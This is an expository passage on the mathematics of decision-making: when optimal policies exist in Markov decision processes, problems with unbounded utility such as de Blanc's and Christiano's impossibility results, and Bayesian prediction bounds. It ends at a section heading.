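*Conditions for Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Schäl, 1975) proved that a stationary optimal policy exists under either of two conditions. Both require the set of actions available in each state to be compact, and both cover discounted sums of bounded rewards.

Condition (S) requires the reward to be upper semicontinuous in the action, and the probability of every measurable set of next states to vary continuously with the action. It requires only measurability in the state. Every function on a finite set is continuous, so an agent with finitely many actions satisfies (S). Its state space can then be any Borel subset of a Polish space, which covers real-valued observations.

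Condition (W) follows a 1968 theorem of Ashok Maitra. It requires the reward to be upper semicontinuous in the state and action jointly, and the distribution of the next state to be weakly continuous in both. Also, if states $s_n$ converge to $s$, any limit of actions available in the $s_n$ must be available in $s$.

With infinitely many actions, compactness alone does not guarantee a best action. Suppose an action $a$ in [0, 1] moves the agent to position $a$, and a position is worth $a$ if $a < 1$ and 0 otherwise. Actions closer to 1 are better, but 1 itself is worth 0, so the agent has no best action. Condition (W) fails because the reward is not upper semicontinuous in the position. Condition (S) fails because the probability of landing exactly on 1 jumps from 0 to 1 at $a = 1$. If the move had a small random error with a probability density, the probability of every set of positions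 would vary continuously with $a$, and a best action would exist.

*Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk, 2012) makes the same comparison for a firm managing an inventory. The continuity condition in (S) holds if demand is a continuous random variable, whereas weak continuity holds for any distribution of demand. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) uses the same two alternatives for agents that face constraints.

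Schäl's theorem also says that if an action is a limit of actions that are optimal for $n$ steps as $n$ grows, it is optimal for the infinite horizon. This can fail without semicontinuity, as a simplified version of one of Schäl's examples shows. An agent chooses a number $a$ from [0, 2] once and for all. Any choice from 1 upwards costs 2, and choosing 0 costs 3. A choice between 0 and 1 costs 1 immediately and another 2 after step $1/a$. For a horizon of $n$ steps, the agent does best to choose a positive number below $1/n$, so that the second cost falls outside the horizon. These choices converge to 0, which costs 3, but over an infinite horizon it is best to choose 1 or more, at a cost of 2. If choosing 0 cost only 1, the cost would be lower semicontinuous and 0 would be optimal for every horizon.

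### When bad actions are expensive

Schäl notes that compactness can be too restrictive in practice, since a firm may be able to order any quantity of stock. We can instead require only that the low-cost actions lie in a compact set. A cost function is inf-compact in the action if, for every number $\lambda$, the actions that cost at most $\lambda$ form a compact set. In any sequence of actions whose costs approach the infimum, all but finitely many actions lie in one such set. Inf-compactness also implies lower semicontinuity, so by the extreme value theorem, some action attains the infimum.

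Suppose the state is a real number $x$, the agent may choose any real number $a$, and the cost is

$$(x+a)^2 + a^2 = 2\left(a + \tfrac{x}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{x^2}{2}.$$

The best action is $a = -x/2$, which has cost $x^2/2$. The actions with cost at most $\lambda$ form a closed, bounded interval around $-x/2$, or the empty set if $\lambda < x^2/2$.

The example extends to an infinite horizon. Let the next state be $x + a$ plus a random shock with mean 0 and finite variance, and let the agent discount costs by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per step. The lowest expected total cost has the form $Kx^2$ plus a constant. Minimising the present cost plus $\gamma$ times the future cost gives

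$$K = \frac{1+\gamma K}{2+\gamma K},$$

and the best action is $-Kx$. For $\gamma = 0$ this is the one-step answer, $K = 1/2$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, $K$ is about 0.607, and as $\gamma$ tends to 1 it tends to $(\sqrt{5}-1)/2$, about 0.618. The states, actions and costs can all be arbitrarily large, yet a best policy exists for every $\gamma < 1$.

Inf-compactness in each state separately does not guarantee a best plan when the agent plans ahead. Suppose the agent first picks a state $x$ in [0, 1] at a cost of $x$, and then picks a number $a \ge 0$. In state 0, picking $a$ costs $1 + a$. In any other state it costs the smaller of $1 + a$ and $|a - 1/x|$, so $a = 1/x$ has cost 0. The cost is continuous, and in every state the actions with cost at most any given bound form a compact set. But the agent can achieve a total cost of $x$ for any $x > 0$, while choosing $x = 0$ costs at least 1, so there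 is no best plan. This happens because the zero-cost action $1/x$ tends to infinity as $x$ tends to 0.

Feinberg and colleagues rule this out by requiring that whenever a sequence of states converges and the costs of the actions taken in them stay below some bound, those actions have a limit point that is available in the limiting state. Together with weakly continuous transitions and a lower semicontinuous cost that is bounded below, but not necessarily above, this guarantees a stationary optimal policy under discounting. *On the Convergence of Optimal Actions for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that Maitra's and Schäl's compact action sets are a special case. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (2013) uses a similar condition to extend the classical theorem that an optimal value varies continuously with the parameters of a problem.

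Recent work mostly relies on these conditions. *Spatial Supply Repositioning with Censored Demand Data* (2025) checks Feinberg's conditions for a problem about moving vehicles between locations. *Kernel Mean Embedding Topology* (2025) allows general states but assumes the action space is compact. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) does the same, and applies the weak continuity condition to a "state" that summarizes the agent's information. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) proves that a stationary policy can be optimal for an agent that guards against errors in its model, again under sufficient conditions from earlier work.

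*On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (2025) remarks that one can always assume a compact action space without loss of generality. This places the actions inside a larger compact space, but the problem remains because the set of actions the agent may actually take need not be closed in that space. For example, the positive integers are not closed in the compact space formed by adding $\infty$ to them.

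### Long-run average reward

An agent that doesn't discount can instead maximise its long-run average reward, the limit of its expected average reward over the first $N$ steps. If this limit doesn't exist, authors use the lower or upper limit. The rewards in any finite number of steps don't affect this average, so the value may not be continuous even when the policy space is compact.

A standard example has states 1, 2, 3, .... In state $i$, the agent can stay and receive $1 - 1/i$, or advance to state $i+1$ and receive 0. A deterministic stationary policy advances until the first state $i$ where it stays, then remains there forever and averages $1 - 1/i$. If it never stays, it averages 0. The supremum of these averages is 1, but no such policy attains it. Xia, Guo and Cao (2020), in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*, point out that the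 space of stationary policies is compact here, but the average is discontinuous at "always advance". They contrast this with a version where staying in state $i$ costs $1/i$ and advancing costs 0. In that version, the average cost is continuous and always advancing is optimal.

An agent that remembers how long it has stayed can do better. Suppose it stays $i$ times in state $i$ and then advances. It collects $i - 1$ in total over the $i + 1$ steps it spends there. When it leaves state $k$, its average so far is

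$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}(i-1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}(i+1)} = \frac{k-1}{k+3},$$

which tends to 1. The time it spends in any one state becomes negligible compared with the time already past, so the average converges to 1.

An agent can also attain 1 without memory, by randomising. Every deterministic stationary policy falls short, but the Indian Institute of Science lecture *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs* is wrong to say that all stationary policies do. Ross's 1967 technical report, *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models*, had already given an optimal stationary policy that randomises, for a version of the problem with costs. In the present version, the agent stays in state $i$ with probability $i/(i+1)$ and otherwise advances. Its expected reward in state $i$ is then $(i-1)/(i+1)$, which tends to 1 because the agent eventually passes through every state.

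Cyrus Derman had asked whether stationary policies are always good enough if they may randomise. Fisher and Ross (1968), in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes*, showed that they are not. In the example from Ross's report, the agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever it is in state 0, and no cost elsewhere. From state 0 it moves to state 1 or stays put, with equal probability. In each later state $i$ it has two choices. It can try to climb to state $i+1$, but falls back to 0 with probability 1/2. Or it can try to enter a refuge, but falls back to 0 with probability $2^{-i}$, and once inside it has the same probability of falling back at each step. If it always tries the refuge from state $i$, the average time between visits to state 0 is $3 - 2^{1-i}$ steps. Randomising only averages such times, so every stationary policy has an average cost above 1/3. The agent can attain exactly 1/3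 by using the policy for $i = 1$ for a while, then the one for $i = 2$ for long enough, and so on.

An agent that plans for the worst case can benefit from memory even when there are only three states. In an example from *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025), an adversary picks one of two transition laws. The best stationary policy randomises evenly between two actions and earns an average reward of 0. An agent that remembers the outcome of its first action can infer which law holds, and it earns an average of 0.5.

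Sometimes no policy of any kind is optimal. Feinberg and colleagues cite several such examples with finitely many states and compact action sets. A simple one has three states. In the starting state, the agent picks $a$ from [0, 1/2] and receives nothing. It moves to a good state with probability $a$ and to a bad state with probability $a^2$, and otherwise stays where it is. It remains forever in the good state, receiving 1 per step, or in the bad state, receiving 0. If it always picks the same $a > 0$, it ends in the good state with probability

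$$\frac{a}{a + a^2} = \frac{1}{1+a}.$$

This tends to 1 as $a$ tends to 0, but with $a = 0$ the agent never leaves. No policy averages exactly 1, because any chance of reaching the good state brings some chance of reaching the bad one. The actions are compact and everything is continuous, so a best policy would exist with discounting.

To prove that an optimal policy exists for average costs, Feinberg and colleagues add a condition to those they use for discounted costs. For each state, the difference between the lowest discounted cost from that state and the lowest from any state must not go to infinity as $\gamma$ tends to 1. The stay-or-advance chain violates this. In cost form, staying in state $i$ costs $1/i$ and advancing costs 1. From state 1, the agent does best to advance to a state near $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ and stay there, at a total cost of about $2/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. From a state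 far enough along the chain, the cost is as close to 0 as one likes, so the difference goes to infinity.

With finitely many states and actions, an agent that maximizes its ordinary long-run average reward always has a stationary optimal policy. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, show that this depends on how the agent weighs the long run. They weigh the steps by a finitely additive probability, which adds up over finitely many disjoint sets but may not over infinitely many, and give each single step weight 0. At each odd step, their agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 at the next step. Half of the weight is spread evenly over the odd steps. For every $n$, the other half lies entirely on the multiples of $2^n$, although no step is a multiple of every $2^n$.

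The agent can take the later reward just before each multiple of $2^n$ and the earlier reward at all other times, which gives a payoff of $1 - 2^{-n}$. To get 1, it would have to take the later reward so rarely that it lost none of the weight on odd steps. But the set of later rewards would then have no weight in the other half either, and the payoff would be 1/2. So no optimal policy exists, even with randomisation. Flesch and colleagues contrast this with Abraham Neyman's 2023 theorem that every finite problem has a stationary optimal policy if the agent never prefers one stream of rewards to another whose running total is at least as high at every step.

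### Near-optimal policies

If the supremum of the values is finite, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of it, whether or not a best policy exists. Such a policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal. With discounting and bounded rewards, the agent can find one step by step. Suppose that in every state it picks an action within $\delta$ of the best attainable value from there. It loses at most $\delta$ at each step, so its total loss is at most

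$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \cdots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

To be $\varepsilon$-optimal overall, it needs $\delta = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)$. The resulting policy is stationary, and with countably many states and actions its existence doesn't require compactness. *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards* (Harrison, 1972) shows that stationary $\varepsilon$-optimal policies also exist for some problems with unbounded rewards.

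The tolerance for each step shrinks to 0 as $\gamma$ tends to 1. Without discounting, small losses can add up to the loss of all achievable value, so an agent in the waiting game can make a nearly optimal plan at every step and still never act.

*Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (2022) notes that with countably many states, an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy for average reward can also need infinite memory. An example in IISc's lecture shows why. An agent walks outwards from state 1 and can gamble at any state $i$, with probability $1/(i+1)^2$ of losing. If it wins, it receives 2 per step on its way back to state 1, where it starts again. If it loses, it receives nothing from then on. A stationary policy faces the same risk on every trip, so it either loses eventually or never gambles, and averages 0. An agent that counts its trips can go one state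 further each time. If it first gambles at state $k$, it has probability $k/(k+1)$ of never losing, in which case it averages 1. By choosing a large enough $k$, it can bring its expected average as close to 1 as it likes, though it can't reach 1.

A policy that is exactly optimal under discounting can be far from optimal for the long-run average, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. In another of Ross's examples, the agent pays 1 per step until it chooses to switch. If it switches after $n$ steps, it pays nothing for the next $n$ steps and 2 per step forever after. Never switching gives the lowest average cost, 1. But with any discount factor $\gamma < 1$, switching becomes worthwhile once $\gamma^n < 1/2$. So every discounting agent eventually switches, and its average cost is 2.

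## What if utility has no upper bound?

In most of the results so far, rewards lay in [0, 1] and the discount weights had a finite sum, so utility was bounded. Even without those assumptions, a continuous utility function on a compact space of outcomes is bounded, because it has a maximum and a minimum by the extreme value theorem. On the integers or the real line, which are not compact, a continuous utility function can be unbounded. An agent may then have no best choice, even among lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that form a compact set.

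### A small chance of a large payoff

Let lottery $L_n$ pay $n$ with probability $1/n$ and otherwise 0, and let utility equal the payoff. These lotteries are tight. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, choose an integer $N \ge 1/\varepsilon$. The set $\{0, \ldots, N\}$ contains every payoff of the first $N$ lotteries, and each later lottery puts less than $1/N$ of its probability outside it. The lotteries also converge weakly to "0 for certain", because for any bounded continuous $f$

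$$\mathbb{E}[f(L_n)] = \left(1 - \tfrac1n\right) f(0) + \tfrac1n f(n) \to f(0).$$

But every $L_n$ has expected value 1, and the limit has expected value 0. Tightness limits the probability of outcomes outside a compact set, but not how much those outcomes contribute to expected utility.

If $L_n$ pays $n^2$ instead, its expected value is $n$. The lotteries and their limit still form a compact set, but none of them is best. There may be no best lottery even when the expected values are bounded. For example, if $L_n$ pays $n - 1$, its expected value is $1 - 1/n$, and no lottery attains the supremum.

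Large losses cause less trouble. If $L_n$ loses $n$ with probability $1/n$, every $L_n$ has expected value $-1$ and the limit is worth 0, so the value jumps upwards, which upper semicontinuity allows. More generally, suppose $u$ is continuous and bounded above. For each $k$, the function $\max(u, -k)$ is bounded and continuous, so its expectation is continuous in the lottery. As $k$ grows, these expectations decrease to the expectation of $u$, so the expectation of $u$ is upper semicontinuous. Any non-empty compact set of lotteries therefore contains a best one.

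*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) includes a theorem about expected utility when the distribution of the programs' fitness converges to the highest reachable level $f^*$. If average utility is a continuous function of fitness on $[0, f^*]$, expected utility converges to the average utility at $f^*$. Because this interval is compact, continuity implies that average utility is bounded. According to the paper, the theorem has no direct analogue when fitness can grow without limit.

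### Uniform integrability

A utility function $u$ is uniformly integrable over a family $F$ of lotteries if

$$\sup_{P \in F} \mathbb{E}_P\big[\,|u|\,\mathbf{1}_{|u| > K}\big] \to 0 \quad \text{as } K \to \infty.$$

In words, outcomes with utility beyond $\pm K$ contribute little to expected utility under every lottery in the family at once. When $L_n$ pays $n$, this supremum is 1 for every $K$, because once $n > K$, all the expected value of $L_n$ comes from a payoff above $K$.

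Expected utilities do converge if $u$ is uniformly integrable over $F$. Let lotteries $P_n$ in $F$ converge weakly to $P$, and let $u$ be continuous. Fix $\varepsilon > 0$ and choose $K$ so that the expectation of $|u|\mathbf{1}_{\{|u| > K\}}$ is at most $\varepsilon$ under every lottery in $F$. Let $u_K$ be $u$ cut off at $K$ and $-K$. Then $|u - u_K| = g$, where $g = \max(|u| - K, 0)$, and $g$ has expectation at most $\varepsilon$ under every $P_n$. For any $M$, the function $\min(g, M)$ is bounded and continuous, so its expectation under $P$ is the limit of its expectations under the $P_n$ and is also at most $\varepsilon$. Letting $M$ grow gives the same bound for $g$ under $P$. Since $u_K$ is bounded and continuous, its expectations converge too, so for large $n$ the expected utilities of $P_n$ and $P$ differ by at most $3\varepsilon$.

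A non-empty, closed, tight family over which $u$ is uniformly integrable thus contains a best lottery. A best lottery still exists if only the positive part of $u$, which represents gains, is uniformly integrable. *Fatou's Lemma for Weakly Converging Measures under the Uniform Integrability Condition* (2018) proves the version with signs reversed, which suits an agent that minimises costs.

Utility is uniformly integrable if some moment higher than the first is bounded across the family. Suppose $\mathbb{E}_P|u|^{1+\delta} \le C$ for every $P$ in the family and some $\delta > 0$. Wherever $|u| > K$, we have $|u| \le |u|^{1+\delta}/K^\delta$, so the supremum above is at most $C/K^\delta$. If $L_n$ pays $\sqrt n$, its second moment is 1 for every $n$, so the condition holds, and its expected value $1/\sqrt n$ tends to 0. A bounded first moment is not enough, as the original example shows. The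 condition is also not necessary. If $L_n$ pays $n/\log n$ for $n \ge 2$, the expected values tend to 0 and utility is uniformly integrable, but every moment higher than the first is unbounded.

Some decision theorists derive the utility function from preferences over lotteries. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) shows that if such preferences have an expected-utility representation and are preserved under weak limits, utility must be continuous and bounded. Its proof uses lotteries that, like $L_n$, converge to a fixed outcome while their expected utilities do not converge to that outcome's utility.

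*Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (2012) allows unbounded utility by introducing a gauge function $\psi \ge 1$ and admitting only lotteries under which $\psi$ has a finite expectation. We can then call lotteries close only if they also give nearly the same expectations to continuous functions that grow no faster than $\psi$. With $\psi(x) = 1 + |x|$, expected payoff becomes continuous. But $\psi$ has expectation 2 under every $L_n$ and equals 1 at 0, so the $L_n$ no longer converge to anything, and compactness is lost. The gauge also has to suit the utility function, and *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (2023) objects that closeness then depends on the very preferences it is meant to make continuous.

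### Universal priors and unbounded utility

A single lottery on the integers is always tight, but it may have no finite expected utility. The standard example is the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2^n$ dollars if that takes $n$ flips. Each $n$ contributes $2^{-n} \cdot 2^n = 1$ to the expected value, so the total is infinite.

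An agent that takes every computable hypothesis seriously can't avoid this problem. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an unknown function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent knows its values at finitely many inputs and gives positive probability to every computable function that fits them. De Blanc assumes that:

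- some positive computable function of a program's number is a lower bound on the probability of the hypothesis that the program computes;
- some unbounded computable function is a lower bound on the absolute value of utility.

Then the series for expected utility diverges at every untested input $k$.

To prove this, de Blanc builds a hypothesis from each program $n$ that halts on $k$. The hypothesis returns the known values at the tested inputs. On other inputs, it runs program $n$ on $k$ and searches for an output whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the number that program $n$ returned. The new hypothesis's program number is computable from $n$, so its prior probability is at least $1/q(n)$ for some computable, non-decreasing $q$. But the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs returns on $k$ exceeds every computable function of $n$ infinitely often, including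 $q(n)$. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1 in absolute value to the expected utility sum. So a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

The second theorem, from *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), covers an agent that acts repeatedly. The agent assigns every computable environment a positive probability, again with a computable lower bound. Utility depends on the infinite sequence of percepts and is "computably unbounded from above". This means that a program can read certain finite strings of percepts and return a lower bound on the utility of every continuation, and that these bounds can be arbitrarily large, even among strings that begin with what the agent has already seen. The expected utility of any policy is then either $+\infty$ or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded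 from below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The environments in the proof produce the same percepts whatever the agent does, so no choice of policy avoids the problem.

Compactness limits where this theorem applies. De Blanc calls a utility function computable if a program can bound it from above and below using longer and longer parts of the history, with both bounds converging to the true value. Such a function is continuous. With finitely many percepts, the space of percept sequences is compact, so a computable utility function is bounded. With two percepts, a utility function can still be computably unbounded, but it must be discontinuous. An example is the number of 0s before the first 1, with utility 0 if no 1 ever comes. This function takes arbitrarily large values near the sequence 0, 0, 0, …. Wyeth and Hutter require utility to be continuous on a compact space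 of histories, so the theorem does not apply to their agent.

De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid the problem: utility that depends on more than percepts, uncomputable utility, fewer hypotheses, or bounded utility, which he calls perhaps the simplest. His example of an uncomputable utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence, the length of the shortest program that produces it. This gives computable policies a finite expected utility under his sample prior, where program $i$ has weight proportional to $2^{-i}$. But expected utility can be infinite under another prior that meets his conditions, in which an environment of complexity $K$ has weight proportional to $2^{-K}$. Under this prior, environments that just output an encoded integer $n$ have weights of at least a constant times $1/(n \log^2 n)$. The distribution proportional to that bound has infinite entropy, so the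 average length of the shortest program is infinite too.

### Christiano's impossibility results

Both of de Blanc's theorems assume a utility function and a particular kind of prior. Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) assumes neither. It starts from a relation $<$, "worse than", between arbitrary probability distributions over outcomes, and shows that this relation can't have three particular properties at once.

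1. Antisymmetry: $A < B$ and $B < A$ never both hold.
2. Unbounded utilities: there are outcomes $X_0, X_1, X_2, X_4, \ldots$ with $X_0 < \tfrac12 X_0 + \tfrac12 X_1$ and, for every $k \ge 0$, $X_{2^k} < \tfrac12 X_0 + \tfrac12 X_{2^{k+1}}$. Relative to $X_0$, each outcome is more than twice as good as the last.
3. Dominance: if $A_i < B_i$ for every $i$, then $\sum_i p_i A_i < \sum_i p_i B_i$, for any probabilities $p_i$ that sum to 1, including infinitely many of them.

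Christiano then writes one lottery in two ways:

$$\begin{aligned} X_\infty &= \tfrac12 X_0 + \tfrac14 X_1 + \tfrac18 X_2 + \cdots \\ &= \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 X_0 + \tfrac12 X_1\right) + \tfrac14\left(\tfrac12 X_0 + \tfrac12 X_2\right) + \tfrac18\left(\tfrac12 X_0 + \tfrac12 X_4\right) + \cdots \end{aligned}$$

The second property makes each term in the first line worse than the corresponding term in the second line, so dominance gives $X_\infty < X_\infty$, which contradicts antisymmetry. The proof only regroups probabilities, which are non-negative and sum to 1, so both lines describe the same distribution. This answers one commenter's objection that the proof rearranges a divergent series.

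If outcomes can be arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, even a weaker form of dominance fails. It requires only that if every lottery in a mixture is worse than some outcome, the mixture is also worse than that outcome, and likewise for "better". Consider a lottery that gives utilities 1, −3, 9, −27, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. The contributions to expected utility are 1/2, −3/4, 9/8, −27/16, …. If we pair them in order, starting with the first, every pair is worse than an outcome of utility 0. If we leave the first alone and pair the rest in order, every part is better than that outcome. Dominance would therefore require the lottery to be both worse and better than an outcome of utility 0.

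Christiano later became more sympathetic to giving up dominance, and added a version based on indifference. If a lottery has utilities 1, −2, 4, −8, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, the contributions to expected utility are 1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2, …. Each successive pair is as good as 0, so the whole lottery should be too. But if we set the first term aside and pair the rest, the lottery is a half chance of utility 1 and otherwise something as good as 0, which is better than 0.

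### Bounding utility

Bounded utility removes both problems, though Christiano doubts that anyone can simply choose to have it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show what bounded utility commits an agent to. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket would give $10^{50{,}000}$ years but works with probability below $10^{-21}$.

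Suppose additional years can never bring more than 1 unit of utility. Someone with a guaranteed ticket worth 0.9995 should then refuse a 0.999 chance of any number of years. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They call it recklessness to give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain. For an agent that maximises expected value, timidity is equivalent to bounded value and recklessness to unbounded value. Even without expected value, any theory on which "better than" is transitive must be timid or reckless, because finitely many slight reductions lead from certainty to any probability $p > 0$, a step that uses the compactness of $[p, 1]$.

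Bounded utility also affects how people should value their own futures. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, quote Vann McGee's objection that if utility is bounded, a person should trade a thousand years of bliss for a Snickers bar today, provided the bliss starts late enough. The objection assumes that the bar adds the same utility whatever the future holds.

### Restricting the lotteries

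An agent with unbounded utility could instead consider only lotteries with finite expected absolute utility. Finite mixtures of these lotteries are also admissible, as are the results of conditioning them on an event of positive probability. Infinite mixtures may not be, so Christiano's proof does not apply. But finite expectations don't guarantee a best choice. For example, when $L_n$ pays $n^2$, every lottery is admissible and none is best. A best choice exists if the available lotteries form a closed, tight family over which the gains are uniformly integrable.

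For an agent with a universal prior, the restriction means changing its beliefs. We could divide each hypothesis's weight $w$ by $1 + M$, where $M$ is the largest absolute expected utility that any policy has under that hypothesis, and discard hypotheses with infinite $M$. The total contribution is then at most $\sum w M/(1+M)$, which is finite. Commenters on Christiano's post call penalties of this kind "leverage penalties". The drawback is that beliefs depend on preferences, so two agents with the same evidence but different utility functions would disagree about the facts.

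A stricter rule allows only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Christiano replies that if a child may later face infinitely many possible decisions, the parents' choices already have infinitely many possible outcomes. *Utility need not be bounded* instead revises Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference to permit unbounded utility and the better-behaved infinite games, but not St. Petersburg-like ones.

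### Giving up countable dominance

An agent that keeps both unbounded utility and all lotteries must give up dominance over infinitely many cases. Russell and Isaacs illustrate the consequence with Lin, who values every dollar equally and holds a St. Petersburg ticket. Someone across town offers to trade her a ticket for a separate St. Petersburg game plus \$100 for it, and the ride costs \$50. Lin goes, but on the doorstep she learns that the other ticket has won \$16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home \$50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won, so going was certain to leave her worse off than staying at home. In a variant, she pays \$50 to avoid learning how her own ticket turned out.

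Arntzenius and colleagues argue that rationality doesn't require choosing dominant options in infinite cases. Russell and Isaacs reply that this is reasonable when every option is dominated by another, as can happen with infinitely many options, but that Lin had an undominated option, staying at home. They add that defending her choices as rational when taken separately would also excuse violations of dominance in finite cases, which most decision theorists reject. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) argues more optimistically that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory.

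Countable dominance still allows some utilities that are not bounded real numbers. Russell and Isaacs show that complete, transitive preferences satisfy a countable version of the independence axiom exactly when they can be represented by sequences of bounded utilities. The agent compares expected first entries, then expected second entries if the first are tied, and so on. One outcome can therefore be infinitely better than another, but the axiom rules out an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last relative to a fixed baseline.

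This rules out some preferences that look sensible. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a Methuselah who, for any chance $p > 0$, would prefer that chance of enough extra years of life to a dollar for certain. If no finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar, these preferences allow a St. Petersburg game with years of life as prizes, which leads to Lin's losses. Russell and Isaacs think Methuselah's preferences seem fine and the arguments for countable dominance seem strong, and say they are "not sure what to think".

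## Do a Bayesian agent's beliefs converge on the truth?

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior distribution over its hypotheses and updates it to a posterior after each observation. As observations accumulate, the posterior may concentrate on the true hypothesis. The agent's predictions may also become accurate, which is a different kind of convergence. If the hypothesis class doesn't contain the truth, the posterior may or may not settle on something else.

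Predictions can become accurate even if the posterior never concentrates. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses about a coin. Under the first, every toss is fair. Under the second, the first toss lands heads with probability 0.9 and all later tosses are fair. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of the second hypothesis rises to 0.9/1.4, about 0.64, and stays there. But later tosses are fair under both hypotheses, so the agent assigns them the correct probabilities.

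Accurate prediction does not require a compact hypothesis class, as long as the prior gives the truth positive weight. Compactness is neither necessary nor sufficient for the posterior to concentrate on the truth. That depends more on how much prior weight lies on hypotheses that fit the data well.

### Predicting the next observation

Suppose the agent has a countable class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis $\nu$ is a probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations and has prior weight $w_\nu > 0$. The agent predicts with the mixture $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu \nu$. If the agent also acts, we hold its policy fixed. The next section covers the harder problem of learning to act well.

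Let $\mu$ be the true hypothesis and $w$ its prior weight. One of the terms in the mixture is $w\mu$, so $\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w\,\mu(x_{1:n})$ for every sequence $x_{1:n}$ of $n$ observations. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right] \le \ln\frac1w.$$

The left side is the relative entropy of $\mu$ with respect to $\xi$ over the first $n$ observations. It is 0 if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Both probabilities are products of one conditional probability per step, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

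$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\mu[d_t] \le \ln\frac1w,$$

where $d_t$ is the relative entropy of the true probabilities for step $t$ with respect to the agent's prediction, given the past. The bound doesn't depend on $n$, so the infinite sum obeys it too, and $d_t$ tends to 0 with probability 1.

Ray Solomonoff proved a version of this result in 1978, and *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) states it for countably many possible observations. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) calls the inequality $\xi \ge w\mu$ "dominance". The proof never uses a distance between hypotheses, so it needs no compactness assumption. A universal prior gives a hypothesis with an $\ell$-bit program a weight of roughly $2^{-\ell}$, which makes the bound about $\ell \ln 2$.

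The bound also limits the expected number of mistakes. By Pinsker's inequality, if the agent's probability for some event at the next step is wrong by more than $\delta$, then $d_t > 2\delta^2$. The expected number of such steps is therefore at most $\ln(1/w)/(2\delta^2)$. If the truth has prior weight 1/1000, the expected number of steps on which the agent is wrong by more than 0.1 is at most about 345. This bounds only the average, but Lattimore and colleagues also bound the total relative entropy with high probability. For the same prior weight, the total stays below 213 with probability at least 99%, whereas Markov's inequality alone would give a bound of 691.

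The bound is not uniform over an infinite class, because the weights must tend to 0. Let hypothesis $n$ be "$n$ zeros, then ones forever". After $n$ zeros, hypothesis $n$ predicts a one and all later hypotheses predict a zero. The agent's probability for a one is therefore off by at least 1/2 under either hypothesis $n$ or all the later ones. The agent still eventually predicts well under each hypothesis, but there is no step by which it predicts well under all of them. This remains true even if we add the hypothesis "zeros forever", which makes the class compact under weak convergence.

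Total boundedness does help if we measure it by relative entropy. For any hypothesis $\nu$ in the mixture, the same argument gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\right] \le \ln\frac{1}{w_\nu} + \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\nu(x_{1:n})}\right],$$

even if $\mu$ is not in the mixture. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to $K$ hypotheses, and every possible truth is within relative entropy $\varepsilon$ of one of them over $n$ observations. Then the total error is at most $\ln K + \varepsilon$. For coins with a chance of heads between 0.1 and 0.9, about $\sqrt n$ evenly spaced coins keep $\varepsilon$ below 2. The total over $n$ tosses is then at most roughly $\tfrac12 \ln n + 2$, so the average error per toss tends to 0 uniformly over the class. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar logarithmic bound for smooth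 continuous classes, where each single hypothesis has prior weight 0.

### Merging of opinions

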